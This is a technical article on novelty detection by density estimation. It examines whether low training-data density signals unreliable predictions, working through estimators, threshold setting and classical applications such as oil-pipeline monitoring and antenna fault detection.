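# Novelty detection by density estimation, and whether predictions are unreliable where training data are sparse

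## What the method does and what it assumes

Novelty detection by density estimation is a way of deciding when to distrust a machine-learning system's predictions. Alongside a system trained to predict, say, a diagnosis from a scan, developers fit a second model that describes only where the training inputs were plentiful and where they were sparse. If a new input falls in a sparse region, the second model flags it, and the operator can withhold the prediction or pass the case to a person. The method is easy to add to an existing system because it needs no examples of past failures and no correct answers for the new inputs. It assumes that the system is unreliable wherever its training data were sparse.

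Flagging low-density inputs can be useful even when there are no predictions to check. Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, describe a breast-screening application in which a model learns the density of normal mammograms. The system marks regions of a new image that get a low value so that an experienced clinician, who is looking for such abnormalities, can examine them. Bishop had already linked novelty to the reliability of a trained network's outputs in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Using novelty to judge whether predictions are reliable requires more assumptions than using it to find unusual mammograms.

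### The predictor and the density of its inputs

A predictor is a function that a learning procedure has fitted to examples. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard case. The training data are pairs of an input $x$ and an outcome $y$, all drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The procedure searches a family of candidate functions for one with low average loss on those pairs, hoping that its loss will also be low on fresh draws from the same distribution. The result is a classifier if $y$ is a category and a regression model if $y$ is a number. Low average loss on fresh draws does not show how reliable an individual prediction is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient, for example, wants to know how reliable a test is in her particular case.

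The inputs have a distribution that can be described without reference to their outcomes. Suppose each input is a single continuous measurement. The probability that it equals exactly 1.2 is zero, so statisticians work with a density, which is the probability of landing in a narrow interval around a point, divided by the interval's width. The standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) has a density of 0.399 at its peak. An interval of width 0.01 there contains about 0.4% of draws, not 39.9%. Probability is density multiplied by width or, more generally, added up over a region, so a narrow region of high density can hold less probability than a wide region of low density.

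Densities also depend on how the input is recorded. Switching from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, which is harmless because the points keep the same order. A nonlinear change can alter the order. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that $p(x)$ is not invariant to a change of coordinates. For example, under a standard normal distribution, the point $x=0$ has density 0.399 and the point $x=-1$ has density 0.242, so $x=-1$ counts as more novel. If we record $u=e^x$ instead of $x$, the same two points have densities 0.399 and 0.658, and $x=0$ counts as more novel.

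The input density enters the full description of the data as one of two factors:

$$p(x,y)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x).$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the joint density of inputs and outcomes, $p(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for a given input, and $p(x)$ is the input density, which Jordan and Bishop also call the unconditional density. A predictor estimates $p(y\mid x)$ or some summary of it, such as the most likely class or the mean. The novelty detector models only $p(x)$.

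The density model is fitted without labels, so it does not depend on what is being predicted. If one collection of photographs is labeled twice, first by the animal in the picture and then by whether the scene is indoors, the two sets of labels yield two predictors with different mistakes. A detector fitted to the raw photographs is the same in both cases. Any connection between its flags and a given predictor's errors must therefore come from outside the density model. The distribution of inputs can also change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same, which is called covariate shift. This happens, for example, when a clinic begins to see older patients but the risk at each age does not change.

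### A worked example

Let the training inputs follow the standard normal distribution, and suppose, generously, that the detector has this density exactly right. Its designer decides to accept the densest region that holds 95% of the inputs. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define such a region as a density level set: the smallest set of the form "density above some threshold" that contains at least the chosen share of the probability. For the bell curve it is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, and the threshold is the density at its two ends:

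$$p(\pm 1.96)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-1.96^2/2}\approx 0.058.$$

The detector flags any input whose density is below 0.058. In practice, people usually use the negative logarithm of the density as a novelty score, which grows as the input becomes less typical. The score is 0.92 at the centre, 2.84 at the threshold and 5.42 at $x=3$. The logarithm preserves the ranking, so the detector flags the same inputs either way.

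The detector flags an input at $x=2$, where the density is 0.054, even though nothing is wrong with it. By construction, 5% of inputs from the training distribution fall outside the accepted interval, so the detector flags them, and a better density estimate would not change that. If 990 ordinary inputs arrive with ten strange ones at $x=6$, the detector flags all ten and about 50 of the ordinary ones, so about five flags in six fall on inputs from the training distribution.

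The method in this example flags inputs without using $y$, so the example doesn't show whether a predictor does well on them.

### From a low density to a distrusted prediction

Three claims have to hold before "the estimated density is low here" gives a reason for "do not trust this prediction".

1. The estimate is accurate: where the fitted density is low, the true density is low too.
2. Low density marks inputs that are unlike the training data.
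3. The predictor errs on inputs of that kind.

Each of them can fail while the other two hold. Accuracy depends partly on sample size. Ruff and colleagues warn that a density estimate can be biased when there are too few samples, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that even choosing the right kind of density model is hard with little data. A detector fitted to fifty patients may assign a low density to the fifty-first, even if that patient is ordinary.

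Low density can be a poor sign of unfamiliarity even when the true density is known. The input at $x=2$ is merely uncommon, and the logarithm example shows that the ranking depends on the coordinates. A predictor can also be right about inputs that really are unfamiliar. If the outcome is a straight-line function of the input, a straight line fitted to plenty of data will predict accurately even far outside the training set.

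Authors often merge the claims into one. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) gives the bluntest version, that inputs with high training density have low "epistemic" uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) "and vice-versa". Hüllermeier and Waegeman more cautiously describe low density as a proxy for such uncertainty. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues trace the practice to a belief that a network's knowledge is equivalent to the information in its training set. If that were literally true, an input's distance from the training set would measure the network's lack of knowledge about it.

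Ignorance is only one reason a prediction can be wrong. Noise is variation in the outcome that remains even when the input is known exactly, as with a fair coin toss, and no amount of data removes it. Estimation uncertainty is uncertainty about the fitted function due to limited data, and more data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster, who can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50% on one day but may be unsure of her 20% estimate for another because she has few comparable days to go on. Misspecification means that no function in the chosen family matches the true relation, so even the best available one is wrong for some inputs.

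Of these sources of error, only estimation uncertainty is directly linked to density, because more training examples near $x$ would reduce it. The amount of noise at a point need not depend on how many training inputs lie near it. So the claim that a predictor errs where density is low is about estimation uncertainty, and we can infer little about total error from it unless estimation uncertainty makes up most of that error.

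### Rare, foreign and wrongly predicted inputs

A density model with a threshold identifies rare inputs. It does not have the information needed to determine whether an input comes from another source or whether the prediction will be wrong. People who use novelty detectors tend to confuse both of these questions with whether the input is rare.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a distribution other than the one that produced the training data. How likely an input is to be OOD depends on a comparison. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is foreign are proportional to

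$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

and the detector has only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, the training data centred at 0 and the foreign data at 2. The ratio is then $e^{2x-2}$, which rises steadily from left to right. An input at $x=-3$ is very rare, with a density of 0.004, yet it is about 3,000 times more probable under the training distribution than under the foreign one. At $x=1.5$ the density is a comfortable 0.13, well inside the accepted region, and the foreign distribution is the likelier source if the two are equally common. The threshold from the worked example would let through about 48% of the foreign inputs.

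Ranking inputs by training density alone would be correct if foreign inputs were spread evenly over the whole space, because the numerator, the density of foreign inputs, would then be constant. Ruff and colleagues observe that some well-known detectors implicitly assume this. The assumption is a reasonable default when nothing is known about the foreign inputs, but training data cannot confirm it.

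Researchers usually evaluate a novelty score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, show that this area is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (in their medical setting, a diseased subject above a healthy one). A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

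With foreign inputs as the positive cases, the exact density scores about 0.86 in the two-curve example. Ranking inputs by the size of $x$ scores 0.92, the highest possible value in this example. Li and colleagues note that moving the centre of the fitted curve towards minus infinity also approaches this optimum. Doing so improves detection of these particular foreign inputs, even though the model describes the training data less and less accurately.

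The meaning of an AUROC depends on which cases counted as positive. If they were foreign inputs, a high value shows that the score separates two sources of data. For a safeguard, the positive cases should be wrong predictions. Guérin and colleagues make this explicit by defining a predictor's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope. Changing the predictor therefore changes the scope and the perfect monitor, but not which inputs belong to the training distribution.

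A classifier can be right about inputs unlike its training data, and rejecting those inputs makes the system less useful without making it safer. The dangerous error is accepting a familiar-looking input that the classifier gets wrong. Being unlike the training data guarantees a wrong prediction only when the input belongs to a class the classifier has no label for, such as a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

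Whether an input lies outside the training distribution is also harder to determine than whether a prediction is wrong. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and ran a trained classifier on them. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. One can count the errors at every step because the true labels are available, but there is no comparable way to determine at which step the photographs stopped belonging to the training distribution.

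*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) makes similar distinctions in aviation. It separates checking whether an image is plausible for the operating environment from checking whether the network's outputs look statistically atypical. It adds a third check, on whether the network's internal representation contains the features its prediction relies on. If those features are missing, the system should discard the prediction. An image can pass as valid and produce a confident prediction even when they are absent.

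### Novelty, anomaly, outlier and OOD detection

The literature uses several names for closely related tasks, and uses them inconsistently. *A review of novelty detection* (2014) has the broadest definition, in which novelty detection classifies test data that "differ in some respect" from the training data. Ruff and colleagues report a finer distinction, using cats as the example of a training distribution. A dog is an anomaly, because it comes from a different distribution; a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier; and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, because the distribution itself has changed. They then drop the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. That is reasonable when describing methods, but it obscures the difference between a rare example from the training distribution and an example from a different distribution.

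Later surveys divide the field differently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the training data are clean in novelty detection but may contain abnormal cases in anomaly detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty detection as the search for classes absent from training. It separates this from outlier detection, which picks odd members out of a dataset that is all available at once. A detector that models only $p(x)$ fits the 2014 definition best, because without labels it cannot distinguish a new class from an odd member of an old one.

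According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection also concerns new classes, because people normally want a predictor to handle inputs that differ only in style. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be right to reject any input that deviates from the training distribution. They also offer an alternative definition, in which OOD inputs are those "to which the model cannot or does not want to generalize". Under that definition, whether an input is OOD depends partly on what the predictor can do, so a model of $p(x)$ alone cannot determine it.

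## Fitting the density and setting the threshold: the classical method

In the early 1990s it was hard to show that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine use, which limited the use of such networks in industry. Bishop presented *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* at a conference in Amsterdam in September 1993 and published a journal version the next year. He identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important potential source of errors. He investigated how an input's degree of novelty relates to the reliability of the output, and demonstrated a quantitative way to assess novelty, using a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines.

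*Multiphase Flow Monitoring in Oil Pipelines* (1995) describes the origin of that application. Offshore platforms produce oil mixed with water and gas. Separating them at sea is expensive, so operators send the mixture through a single pipe. They still need to know how much of it is oil, to manage the reservoir and to measure what they hand over when the oil changes owner. The oil fraction is difficult to derive from the physics of the flow, but a network can learn to estimate it from enough labelled examples. The network returns a fraction for any set of readings, even from a kind of flow absent from its training data, and its output doesn't show whether that fraction is wrong.

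In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) gives the input density $p(x)$ "an important role in validating the predictions of trained networks". He considers only distributions that stay fixed over time. Pipeline data may not meet this condition. If the share of water rises as a field ages, ordinary readings will drift into regions where the original data were sparse, and a density model fitted in the first year will flag more and more of them.

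### Doubting a prediction and finding a fault

Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, built a similar safeguard for the large antennas that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. His monitor reads the antenna's motor current, tachometer voltages and other sensors 50 times a second, cuts the record into four-second windows of 200 samples, and computes 12 features from each. A small neural network with eight hidden units uses these features to estimate the probability that the antenna is normal and the probability of each of three common faults (a failed tachometer, a noisy tachometer and a short-circuited amplifier).

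Those four probabilities have to add up to one, but a large antenna can fail in thousands of ways. Although each rare fault is very unlikely, at least one will probably occur eventually, and the network then has to divide all its probability among four wrong answers.

Smyth's remedy was to add a fifth state, "unknown". He fitted a density model $p(x)$ to all the training windows without their labels, and he assumed a second density, $q(x)$, for inputs from unknown states. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of an unknown state, Bayes' rule gives

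$$P(\text{unknown}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}.$$

The monitor multiplies each of the network's four probabilities by one minus the probability of an unknown state. If the network gives 0.95 to a failed tachometer and the probability of an unknown state is 0.8, the monitor reports 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for the failed tachometer. Low density therefore lowers the network's confidence gradually, and the system has no separate step for discarding a prediction.

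Smyth tested the monitor on a 34-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, introducing two known faults for 15 minutes each over an hour. Between the eighth and tenth minutes, before he introduced any fault, the monitor classified the antenna's state as unknown. This looked like a false alarm until he checked the sensor data and found large transients (brief disturbances) of unknown origin. At the same moment, the network without the density model had switched from "normal" to one of the known faults. In further tests he left some of the known faults out of training and presented them later, and the monitor classified them as unknown in every case.

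This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from one application and Smyth gives no false-alarm rate. The full monitor's output was also much steadier than the plain network's, but Smyth attributes that to a hidden Markov model, which links each window's state to those before it, so the steadiness isn't evidence for the density model. A classifier built from densities alone found unknown states about as well as the combined monitor but was significantly worse at telling the known ones apart, which is a good reason to keep the predictor and the density model separate.

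Other groups in the same years used density models without a predictor whose outputs needed checking. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled "normal" states in a medical signal and looked for epileptic seizures as departures from them. Tarassenko, Hayton and colleagues (1995), in *Novelty detection for the identification of masses in mammograms*, worked on the breast-screening task described earlier, when UK radiologists had to read three million mammograms a year. Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues, in *Novelty detection in jet engines*, modelled the vibration spectra of engines during pass-off tests, which an engine must pass before delivery. They called the unconditional density $p(x)$ the best statistical description of normality.

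In those three applications, a flag is correct if there is a seizure, a mass or a faulty engine, whereas in Bishop's, a flag is useful only if the network's output is wrong. Smyth's monitor serves both purposes, since an unknown fault is worth finding in itself and is also an input for which none of the network's possible outputs is correct.

The reason for using a density model also differs between the two jobs. According to *A review of novelty detection*, people typically use one when they have too few abnormal examples to model the abnormal classes directly. This is true of jet engines. Someone validating a predictor often has plenty of failures, because the predictor will get some of any labelled test set wrong, but they have no examples of errors on kinds of input that nobody has collected yet.

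### Estimating the density

**A single Gaussian.** The simplest estimate is one bell-shaped cloud. For an input with $d$ features, mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of how the features vary together),

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\,e^{-D^2/2},\qquad D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $x$ lies from the centre after allowing for the spread and correlation of the features. Suppose two features both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The inputs $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$ have the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but $D^2$ is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second. By Mahalanobis distance, about 12% of training inputs lie further out than $(2,2)$, and essentially none lie further out than $(2,-2)$. Checking each feature separately would miss the second input.

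The Gaussian fits poorly when the data form more than one group. If half of the training inputs lie around −3 and half around +3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 3.04. Its density is 0.131 at zero, where there are almost no data, and only 0.081 at the middle of each group, so an input in the gap would count as more normal than a typical training input. The number of parameters also grows quickly with the number of features $d$, because the covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, which is 78 for Smyth's 12 features and about 4.7 million for a 32-by-32 colour image. Unless there are more training inputs than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse and $D$ cannot be computed.

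**A Gaussian mixture.** A mixture adds up $M$ Gaussians, each with a weight $\pi_i$:

$$p(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,p_i(x).$$

Jordan and Bishop describe it as essentially a probabilistic form of clustering. With the right weights, means and variances it can approximate any density as closely as one likes, as Bishop notes. The usual way to find them is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step works out, for each training input $x_n$, how much of it belongs to each component:

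$$r_{ni}=\frac{\pi_i\,p_i(x_n)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_j(x_n)}.$$

If two equally weighted components of standard deviation 1 sit at 0 and 4, an input at 1 belongs 98.2% to the left component and 1.8% to the right. The maximisation step then recomputes each component's mean and covariance as averages over the data, weighted by these shares. It also sets each component's weight to its average share. Each round raises the likelihood of the training data or leaves it unchanged, and the rounds repeat until the procedure converges.

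The fitting procedure may settle on a poor solution, so practitioners run it from several starting points. Another problem arises when a component shrinks onto a single training input, because its density there grows without limit. A one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a peak density of about 399, and the likelihood increases as the component narrows further. Practitioners usually prevent this by setting a minimum width.

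The number of components is also a choice, and it matters most far from the data. Where there are no training data, the mixture's density depends on the widths of the nearest components and on the assumption that their tails are Gaussian. A novelty detector relies on the density model in those regions, but the likelihood used to fit the model depends mainly on regions where data were plentiful.

**A Parzen estimate.** The Parzen or kernel estimate does without clusters. It puts a small bump on every training input and averages them:

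$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

$K$ is the shape of the bump, here a standard Gaussian, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. Take four training inputs, at 1, 2, 3 and 7, with $h=1$. At $x=5$ the distances to them are 4, 3, 2 and 2, and the Gaussian has heights 0.0001, 0.0044, 0.0540 and 0.0540 at those distances. The sum is 0.1125, and dividing by 4 gives a density of 0.028. The same calculation with other bandwidths gives quite different pictures:

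| Bandwidth | Density at 2 (middle of the group) | Density at 5 (the gap) | Density at 7 (the lone input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.399 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 0.221 | 0.028 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.060 |

At the narrowest bandwidth, the lone input looks as normal as the middle of the group, because each training input has its own peak in the estimated density. At the widest bandwidth, the estimated density is higher in the empty gap than at the lone input.

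Choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most likely doesn't work, because it always selects the narrowest. A common alternative is to score each training input with a density built from all the others and choose the bandwidth with the highest total log score. In this example the totals are about −154, −16.5 and −10.5 for the three bandwidths, so this method selects 3. The result depends almost entirely on the isolated input at 7, because only wide bumps around the other three inputs give it an appreciable density. This is unsurprising with four points, but it shows how a few isolated inputs can make the whole estimate smoother and so hide the gaps.

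**Nearest-neighbour distance.** A still simpler novelty score is $r_k(x)$, the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest training input. It corresponds to a density estimate,

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(x)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. For the same four inputs and $k=1$, the nearest neighbour of $x=5$ is 2 away, so the estimate is $1/(4\times 2\times 2)=0.0625$. An input at 9 gets the same value, although 5 has training data on both sides of it and 9 has them on only one. This estimate falls off so slowly at large distances that its total over the whole line is infinite, which means it is not a proper density, though its ranking of inputs can still be useful.

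The distance score works poorly when some parts of the data are more tightly packed than others. For example, one group of training inputs might be spaced 0.01 apart and another 1 apart. A new input 0.5 from the edge of the tight group is 50 spacings away, yet it scores as less novel than an ordinary new member of the loose group whose nearest neighbour is 0.6 away. The score also depends on the units of each feature, because a feature recorded in millimetres contributes a thousand times more to the distance than the same feature in metres.

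### Why more features need so much more data

Smyth's neural network used all 12 features, but his density model used only the two he judged most sensitive to changes in the system. His reason was that density models scale badly with the number of inputs when the amount of training data is fixed.

Suppose we divide the range of each feature into ten intervals and want an average of ten training windows in each cell of the resulting grid. With two features, there are 100 cells, so we need 1,000 windows. The antenna's sensors produce one window every four seconds, so collecting them takes 67 minutes. With twelve features, there are a trillion cells, and collecting the ten trillion windows we need would take about 1.3 million years.

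A histogram is a crude estimator, but smoother ones also need more data as the number of features grows. The table shows two other measures for different numbers of features. For data spread evenly over a cube, the middle column gives the share of each feature's range that a smaller cube must cover to contain 1% of the data. For a Parzen estimate of a smooth density with the best possible bandwidth, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, and the last column gives the factor by which $n$ must grow to cut that error to a tenth.

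| Features | Share of each range needed to hold 1% of the data | Growth in data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 18 times |
| 2 | 10% | 32 times |
| 12 | 68% | 10,000 times |
| 30 | 86% | 320 million times |

With 12 features, a neighbourhood that holds 1% of the data covers two-thirds of the range of every feature, so an estimate based on it is hardly local. A narrower neighbourhood would usually be empty.

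The problem is less severe with real data, because their features are correlated. Jordan and Bishop point out that most real datasets are effectively confined to a sub-space with fewer dimensions, and they call the number of dimensions in that sub-space the intrinsic dimensionality. One can try to find the sub-space and estimate the density inside it. Smyth suggested reducing the inputs by projection pursuit, a search for informative low-dimensional views of the data, as a more systematic method than picking two features by judgment, but he had not tried it.

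Reducing the number of features is a particular problem for novelty detection because it can discard what makes an input unusual. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the data lie close to the diagonal line on which both features are equal, so one might keep only the position along that line. The input $(2,-2)$ would then be projected to the exact centre, where the density is highest, because the projection removes its distance from the line, which was the only unusual thing about it. Similarly, Smyth's density model would miss a fault that shows up only in the ten features he left out, but the fault would still affect the network, which uses all twelve.

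### What a density value means

The fitted model gives each new input $x$ a density $\hat p(x)$. The share of inputs below a given density depends on the number of features, so a density of 0.01 does not mean that an input is one in a hundred. For standard normal data with one feature, the density is 0.01 at a distance of 2.7 from the centre, and 0.7% of inputs lie further out. With two features, 6.3% of inputs have a density below 0.01. With twelve, the density is at most 0.000016, so every input falls below 0.01.

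The density also depends on the units, and the effect grows with the number of features. Switching every feature from metres to centimetres divides a one-feature density by 100 and a twelve-feature density by $10^{24}$. A threshold tuned on one system is therefore meaningless on another, and may be meaningless on the same system after a change of sensors.

A more useful number is the share of ordinary inputs that are at least as unusual as this one:

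$$F(x)=P\big(p(X)\le p(x)\big),$$

where $X$ is a fresh draw from the training distribution. To estimate it, one sets aside some ordinary inputs that played no part in fitting the density and counts how many have a density no higher than that of $x$. Changing the units no longer matters. An $F$ of 0.02 means that 2% of ordinary inputs are this unusual or more so. It is neither the probability that $x$ is an ordinary input nor the probability that the prediction is right.

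### Setting the threshold

The most direct rule is to set the threshold at the lowest density of any training input and flag new inputs whose density is lower. How well this works depends on whether each training input is included in the density estimate used to score it. In the Parzen example with a bandwidth of 1, the lone input at 7 has the lowest density of the four, 0.100, nearly all of it from its own bump. With a threshold of 0.100, the detector flags a new input at 3.8, which has a density of 0.095, even though it is only 0.8 from a training input in the main group. If we score the input at 7 using only the other three, its density falls to 0.000045. With that as the threshold, the detector accepts everything from 1 to 7, including the gap between the main group and the lone input.

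Setting the threshold on held-out data removes this distortion. If the threshold is the lowest density among $n$ held-out inputs, the chance that the next ordinary input falls below it is $1/(n+1)$, or 1% for 99 inputs. This is an average over possible held-out sets. The false-alarm rate for a particular set depends on its lowest-density input, and about one in twenty sets of 99 gives a rate above 3%. A single corrupted record can make the threshold useless.

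The rule also becomes more permissive as data accumulate. For the standard normal distribution, the most extreme of 100 inputs typically lies about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, and the most extreme of 10,000 about 4.0. If a developer collects more ordinary data and reapplies the rule, the detector flags less, even though the same inputs are unusual as before.

Fixing the share of ordinary inputs the detector may flag, at 5% as in the earlier example, avoids this. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the threshold is the 50th lowest density, and the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

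Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on how often inputs arrive. Smyth's monitor produces 21,600 windows a day. On a healthy antenna, a detector that flagged 5% of windows would raise 1,080 flags a day, and one that flagged 0.1% would still raise about 22. Neighbouring windows resemble each other, so the flags would come in bursts, but an operator would still soon start ignoring them. Limiting false flags to one a day requires a rate of about 0.005%, or one window in 21,600, and a sample of 1,000 windows is too small to set the threshold for that rate.

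Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate. The first step is to ask how extreme the most extreme of many ordinary inputs will be. For $m$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the chance that all of them lie within a distance $z$ of the centre is

$$\big(2\Phi(z)-1\big)^m,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that one draw falls below $z$. To keep this chance at 95%, $z$ must be 1.96 for a single input, 4.05 for a thousand and 4.72 for a full day of 21,600 windows. The threshold thus depends on how long the monitor has to run without a false alarm, as well as on the distribution.

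That calculation assumes that the shape of the density is known. When it is not, one can fit a curve to the tail of the held-out novelty scores instead. Under fairly general conditions, scores $S$ above a high level $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(S>s)=P(S>u)\left(1+\xi\,\frac{s-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the tail and $\xi$ determines how heavy it is, with $\xi=0$ as the limiting case of exponential decay. Suppose 5% of ordinary scores exceed the level $u$, and we want one false flag a day. The threshold should then be $7.0\,\sigma$ above $u$ if the tail is exponential, and $15.2\,\sigma$ above if $\xi=0.2$.

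A few dozen tail scores are often too few to distinguish these two values of $\xi$. With the theory, a developer can choose a threshold beyond the range of the held-out data and state what that choice assumes about the tail, but the theory is not a substitute for the missing observations.

Smyth preferred to avoid choosing a threshold at all, since he considered specifying one directly to be problematic. His formula contains one implicitly. He took the density of unknown inputs to be flat over a bounded region, so that $q(x)=1/V$, where $V$ is the region's volume, which amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly. An unknown state is then more probable than all the known ones together when

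$$p(x)<\frac{\pi}{(1-\pi)\,V}.$$

With $\pi=0.01$ and a region of area 100, the threshold is 0.0001. If the designer can rule out enough feature values to shrink the region to an area of 25, the threshold rises to 0.0004 and the monitor detects more. Smyth observes more generally that the model detects novelty better the more tightly one can constrain the features.

His approach replaces an arbitrary threshold with two quantities, $\pi$ and $q(x)$, that engineers can at least debate. He suggested setting $\pi$ so that an unknown failure is at least as likely as any one of the known failures. He had no comparable guide for $q(x)$, and conceded that choosing a density for data of unknown origin is "basically ill-posed".

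Roberts and Tarassenko also wanted fewer thresholds chosen by rule of thumb. They grew their Gaussian mixture during training, a procedure that already involves a threshold, and used the same threshold to screen new data. This leaves one threshold to justify instead of two, but the user still needs a separate way to estimate the false-alarm rate.

### How reviewers divided the field

By 2003 there were so many methods that *Novelty detection* (Markou and Singh, 2003) reviewed them in two parts, one on statistical approaches and one on neural networks. The statistical part covers Gaussian mixtures, Parzen estimates, nearest neighbours, hidden Markov models, clustering and string matching. Markou and Singh considered novelty detection a fundamental requirement of any good classification system, because test data sometimes contain objects that were unknown during training.

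The boundary between their two parts was never firm. Jordan and Bishop had already represented the Gaussian mixture as a neural network, in which each intermediate node computes one component's density and the output node computes their weighted sum. Kernel density estimation and several other classical techniques fit the same scheme. Readers could learn little about what a method measures, or when it would fail, from which part it was in.

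The 2014 survey *A review of novelty detection* sorts methods into five categories. Probabilistic methods estimate the density, for example with Gaussian mixtures or Parzen windows. Distance-based methods use the distance to neighbours or cluster centres. Reconstruction-based methods compress an input and measure how badly they rebuild it. Domain-based methods draw a boundary around the training data. Information-theoretic methods measure how much an input changes a dataset's information content, such as its entropy.

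Domain-based methods avoid estimating the density. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* proposes a function that only marks the region where most of the data lie. This follows the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one should never solve a more general problem than the one at hand. If the user needs only a boundary, estimating the density everywhere is wasted effort. The method also works where the density is not well defined, as when the data lie exactly on a surface within the input space. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) also recommends such boundaries because they require no strong assumptions about the distribution.

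Vapnik's principle is awkward for anyone using novelty to check a predictor, because their goal is to find wrong predictions. A boundary around the training inputs addresses that goal no more directly than a density does.

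## Why sparse data should make predictions less reliable

Theory gives good reasons to expect a predictor to err more where its training data were sparse. Sparse regions have little influence on training and contain few examples from which to estimate the true relation between inputs and outputs. The theory also gives the size of the effect, which depends on more than the density.

### Squared error gives rare inputs little weight

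Most regression models learn by minimising the average squared difference between their outputs and the training outcomes. Bishop works out what this average becomes when the training set is very large. Apart from a constant factor, the expected error of a predictor $f(x)$ is

$$E=\int\big(f(x)-\bar y(x)\big)^2\,p(x)\,dx+\int \mathrm{var}(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $\bar y(x)$ is the mean outcome for inputs at $x$, and $\mathrm{var}(y\mid x)$ is the noise variance there. Training can reduce only the first integral, because the second does not involve $f$. The first integral multiplies the squared misfit at each $x$ by the input density.

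Suppose 99% of a hospital's patients are adults and 1% are children. If predictions are off by 0.1 for every adult, they add $0.99 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0099$ to the error $E$. If they are off by 1 for every child, they add $0.01 \times 1^2 = 0.0100$. Minimising $E$ therefore barely favours one over the other, although the predictions for children are ten times further off.

The weighting matters when a predictor cannot fit well everywhere at once. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ and the predictor is a straight line. If the inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, the best line is flat at a height of 3 and is off by 3 at $x=0$ and by 6 at $x=3$. If the inputs follow the standard normal distribution, the best line is flat at a height of 1 and is off by 1 at $x=0$ and by 8 at $x=3$. Concentrating the data in the middle reduces the error there and increases it at the edge. Classifiers have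 the same tendency, since the cross-entropy loss they usually minimise is also an average over the joint density of inputs and outcomes.

However, a small penalty for errors in sparse regions allows a bad fit there but doesn't cause one. Bishop shows that a sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data predicts the mean outcome $\bar y(x)$ wherever the density is above zero, however low, because improving the fit in one region no longer worsens it in another. For a flexible predictor, the argument that sparse data make predictions less reliable therefore has to rely on real training sets being finite.

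### How one training point narrows the error bars

Bishop conjectured in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, the study with the oil-pipeline application, that the uncertainty of a network's output is roughly inversely proportional to the density of its training inputs. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, including Bishop, derived a relationship of this kind in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (1995).

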